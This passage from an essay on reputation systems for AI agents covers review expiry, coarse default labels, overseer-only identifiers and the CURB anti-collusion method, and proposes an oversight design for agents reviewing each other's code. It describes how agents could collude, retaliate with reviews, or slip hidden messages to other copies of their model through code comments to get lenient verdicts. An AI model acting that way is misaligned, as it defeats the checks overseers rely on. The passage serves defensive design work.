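Deleting old reviews mixes these sellers with others that have no visible record, and buyers are willing to try any seller in that group if enough of them are good. With the numbers above, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas imply that the best policy is to show negative reviews for about eight months and positive ones for at most two. About 42% of sellers can then trade at any time, and four-fifths of what they sell is good. Positive reviews have to expire sooner because they separate good sellers from the unrated group, which lowers what buyers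 will pay those who remain in it.

The model assumes honest reviews, but agents that rate each other could use bad reviews as punishment. A platform for agents should therefore, where possible, base its records on outcomes it has checked.

### Ratings with less detail

Expiry causes its own problem, which Bhaskar and Thomas (2018) solve in *Community Enforcement of Trust* by making records less precise. In their main example, each lender and borrower meet only once. A lender can refuse a loan, and a borrower who gets one can repay or default.

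Suppose a repaid loan earns each side 1, while a default earns the borrower 3 and costs the lender 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and a default stays on a borrower's record for three rounds. A few borrowers default by accident, so some always have a bad record. The community wants lenders to refuse anyone with a default on record. If they do, a borrower with a clean record gains 2 by defaulting but loses three future loans, worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 today, so it repays.

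If lenders can see the date of each default, this arrangement collapses:

1. A borrower in the last round of its exclusion will have a clean record next round if it repays a loan now. It has the same reason to repay as any clean borrower.
2. A lender can see this and earns 1 by lending to it, so exclusion really lasts only two rounds.
3. Defaulting now costs a clean borrower 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is less than the gain of 2. Borrowers default, and lenders stop lending.

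Keeping defaults on record longer does not help, because the same reasoning rules out the last round of exclusion, then the one before it, and so on.

Now suppose lenders see only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last three rounds. The borrowers with a bad label fall into three equal groups:

| Rounds of exclusion left, including this one | Value of future loans lost by defaulting again | Would it repay a loan now? |
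|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.54 | No |
| 3 | 0.73 | No |

A lender that lends to this pool is repaid one time in three and loses 1/3 on average. Lenders therefore refuse, so exclusion lasts the full three rounds and clean borrowers repay. If good loans were much more profitable, lenders might lend to the pool anyway, and the label would have to last longer. The collapse under full detail assumes, as in Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris's work on short memories, that equilibria have to survive small random shocks to payoffs.

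A one-bit label can protect agents from fraud better than a dated history, as long as the label marks only conduct that people want punished.

### Records that only the overseer can read

Accountability requires far more information than these functions do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, calls for standard agent identifiers, registries of models, continuous monitoring and incident reports. Investigators need these to trace harm to whoever caused it. But agents that can read each other's identifiers can also find whoever undercut them.

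The conflict is smaller if overseers and agents see different records. A platform can give each agent a new temporary name for every encounter and a permanent identifier that only the overseer can see and match to those names. In one of the two versions of Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, a separate model rated every step the agents took, and the software stored the ratings in a field that never entered any agent's prompt.

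In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market, an intermediary can similarly read every review and tell buyers only whether it recommends a seller. They prove that a more detailed message would not increase total welfare in their model.

The overseer also has to control who can delete records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies anonymous players who can erase entries from their own records. If they expect to stay in the game for long enough, they almost always choose whatever benefits them most in the current round, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Agents that can edit their own history would probably lose the benefits of reputation in the same way.

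An overseer's actions can reveal what is in a secret log. If a platform suspends a seller minutes after a rival complains, the rival learns that it can punish the seller by complaining. Acting only on verified misconduct, and at fixed intervals, would make complaints less useful as threats.

Hiding identities prevents well-behaved agents from using their own experience to judge a counterpart, so they have to rely on the overseer's judgement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists both the ability to judge others' trustworthiness and the expectation that reputation will matter among the properties likely to affect how interactions turn out.

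### A remedy that needs visible actions

Hiding actions can also rule out other safeguards. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, train pricing agents not to retaliate, using a method called CURB. Each agent's recent history is split according to whether the rival had just set a low or a high price, and the method compares what the agent charged in the two cases. The agent's reward in each round becomes

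profit − λ × D,

where D is 0 if the agent sets its prices in the same way after both, and 1 if the two sets of prices do not overlap. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

If an agent in the duopoly prices high 90% of the time after a high price and 20% of the time after a low one, D is 0.7. With λ at 0.2 and profits measured relative to the collusive profit of 10, the agent loses 1.4 in every round, even when it does not retaliate.

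Two agents that always charge the monopoly price would avoid the penalty, since neither responds to the other. CURB therefore also gives each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts and nobody retaliates. In the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, the two measures together cut the profit gain from 88% to 0.3%. The penalty alone achieved only part of this reduction, and the invented experiences alone did almost nothing. In a quantity-setting market, a stronger version also reduced collusion more than blurring the agents' view did.

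The proof covers only two agents and only collusion that depends on punishment. Firms would also have little reason to adopt a method that lowers their profits. CURB needs to know what rivals charged, so agents could not use it on a platform that hides prices from them. An overseer that sees all prices might calculate the penalty and send each agent only its adjusted reward, but it would need control over how the agents learn.

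### A design for agents that review each other's work

Suppose a company has twenty agents that write software and review each other's changes. It wants careful reviews and no exchange of favours. The overseer assigns a reviewer at random and divides the information like this:

| Information | Which agents see it | When they lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Task, finished work, complete work log, test results | Writer and reviewer | At the end of their session |
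| Private notes and reasoning | The agent that wrote them | At the end of its session |
| Verdict, as a list of defects | A new session that makes the repairs | When the repairs are finished |
| Error rates for each type of work | All reviewers | When the overseer updates them |
| Names and models of writer and reviewer | None | – |
| Results of tests with planted faults | None | – |

Each session covers one job. The wipe at the end removes the agent's entire memory of that job, but the overseer keeps a copy of everything.

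The most important rule is that no session both receives a verdict and gives one. This prevents personal retaliation and contagion, because a reviewer has never received a lenient review to repay or a strict one to punish. The reviewer's reward depends on whether later checks confirm its verdict. The reviewer also gets the complete work log, since Cahyono's agents began waiving checks under a rule they could not satisfy.

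The error rates replace much of what a reviewer would have learned from working with the same partners. Suppose 50 of 100 changes are database queries, 20% of which contain a fault, and the other 50 are changes to on-screen text, 2% of which contain one. A reviewer with time to examine 50 changes thoroughly would find 5.5 of the 11 faults on average by choosing at random, and 10 by examining the queries. If some writers are much less reliable than others, the overseer can send their work to two reviewers without saying why. The overseer doesn't need to label those writers publicly, because the agents cannot choose their partners.

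Under this design, the reviewer and the writer cannot talk to each other. The reviewer cannot ask what an odd piece of code is for, so some changes will take an extra round of repairs.

The main remaining failure is leniency that doesn't depend on history. Two sessions of the same model may overlook the same faults or be too lenient on work that resembles their own, and wiping memory prevents neither. Using a different model as the reviewer may help. The overseer can also plant known faults in 5% of jobs. A reviewer that accepts everything then has a 95% chance of accepting a planted fault within 59 jobs, but one that is only slightly too lenient could go unnoticed for much longer.

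Agents can also pass messages through the work itself. A writer could use a code comment to ask the reviewer for a favourable verdict, or leave a less obvious mark that other copies of the same model recognise. Removing all comments would close part of this channel, but reviewers need some of them to understand the code.
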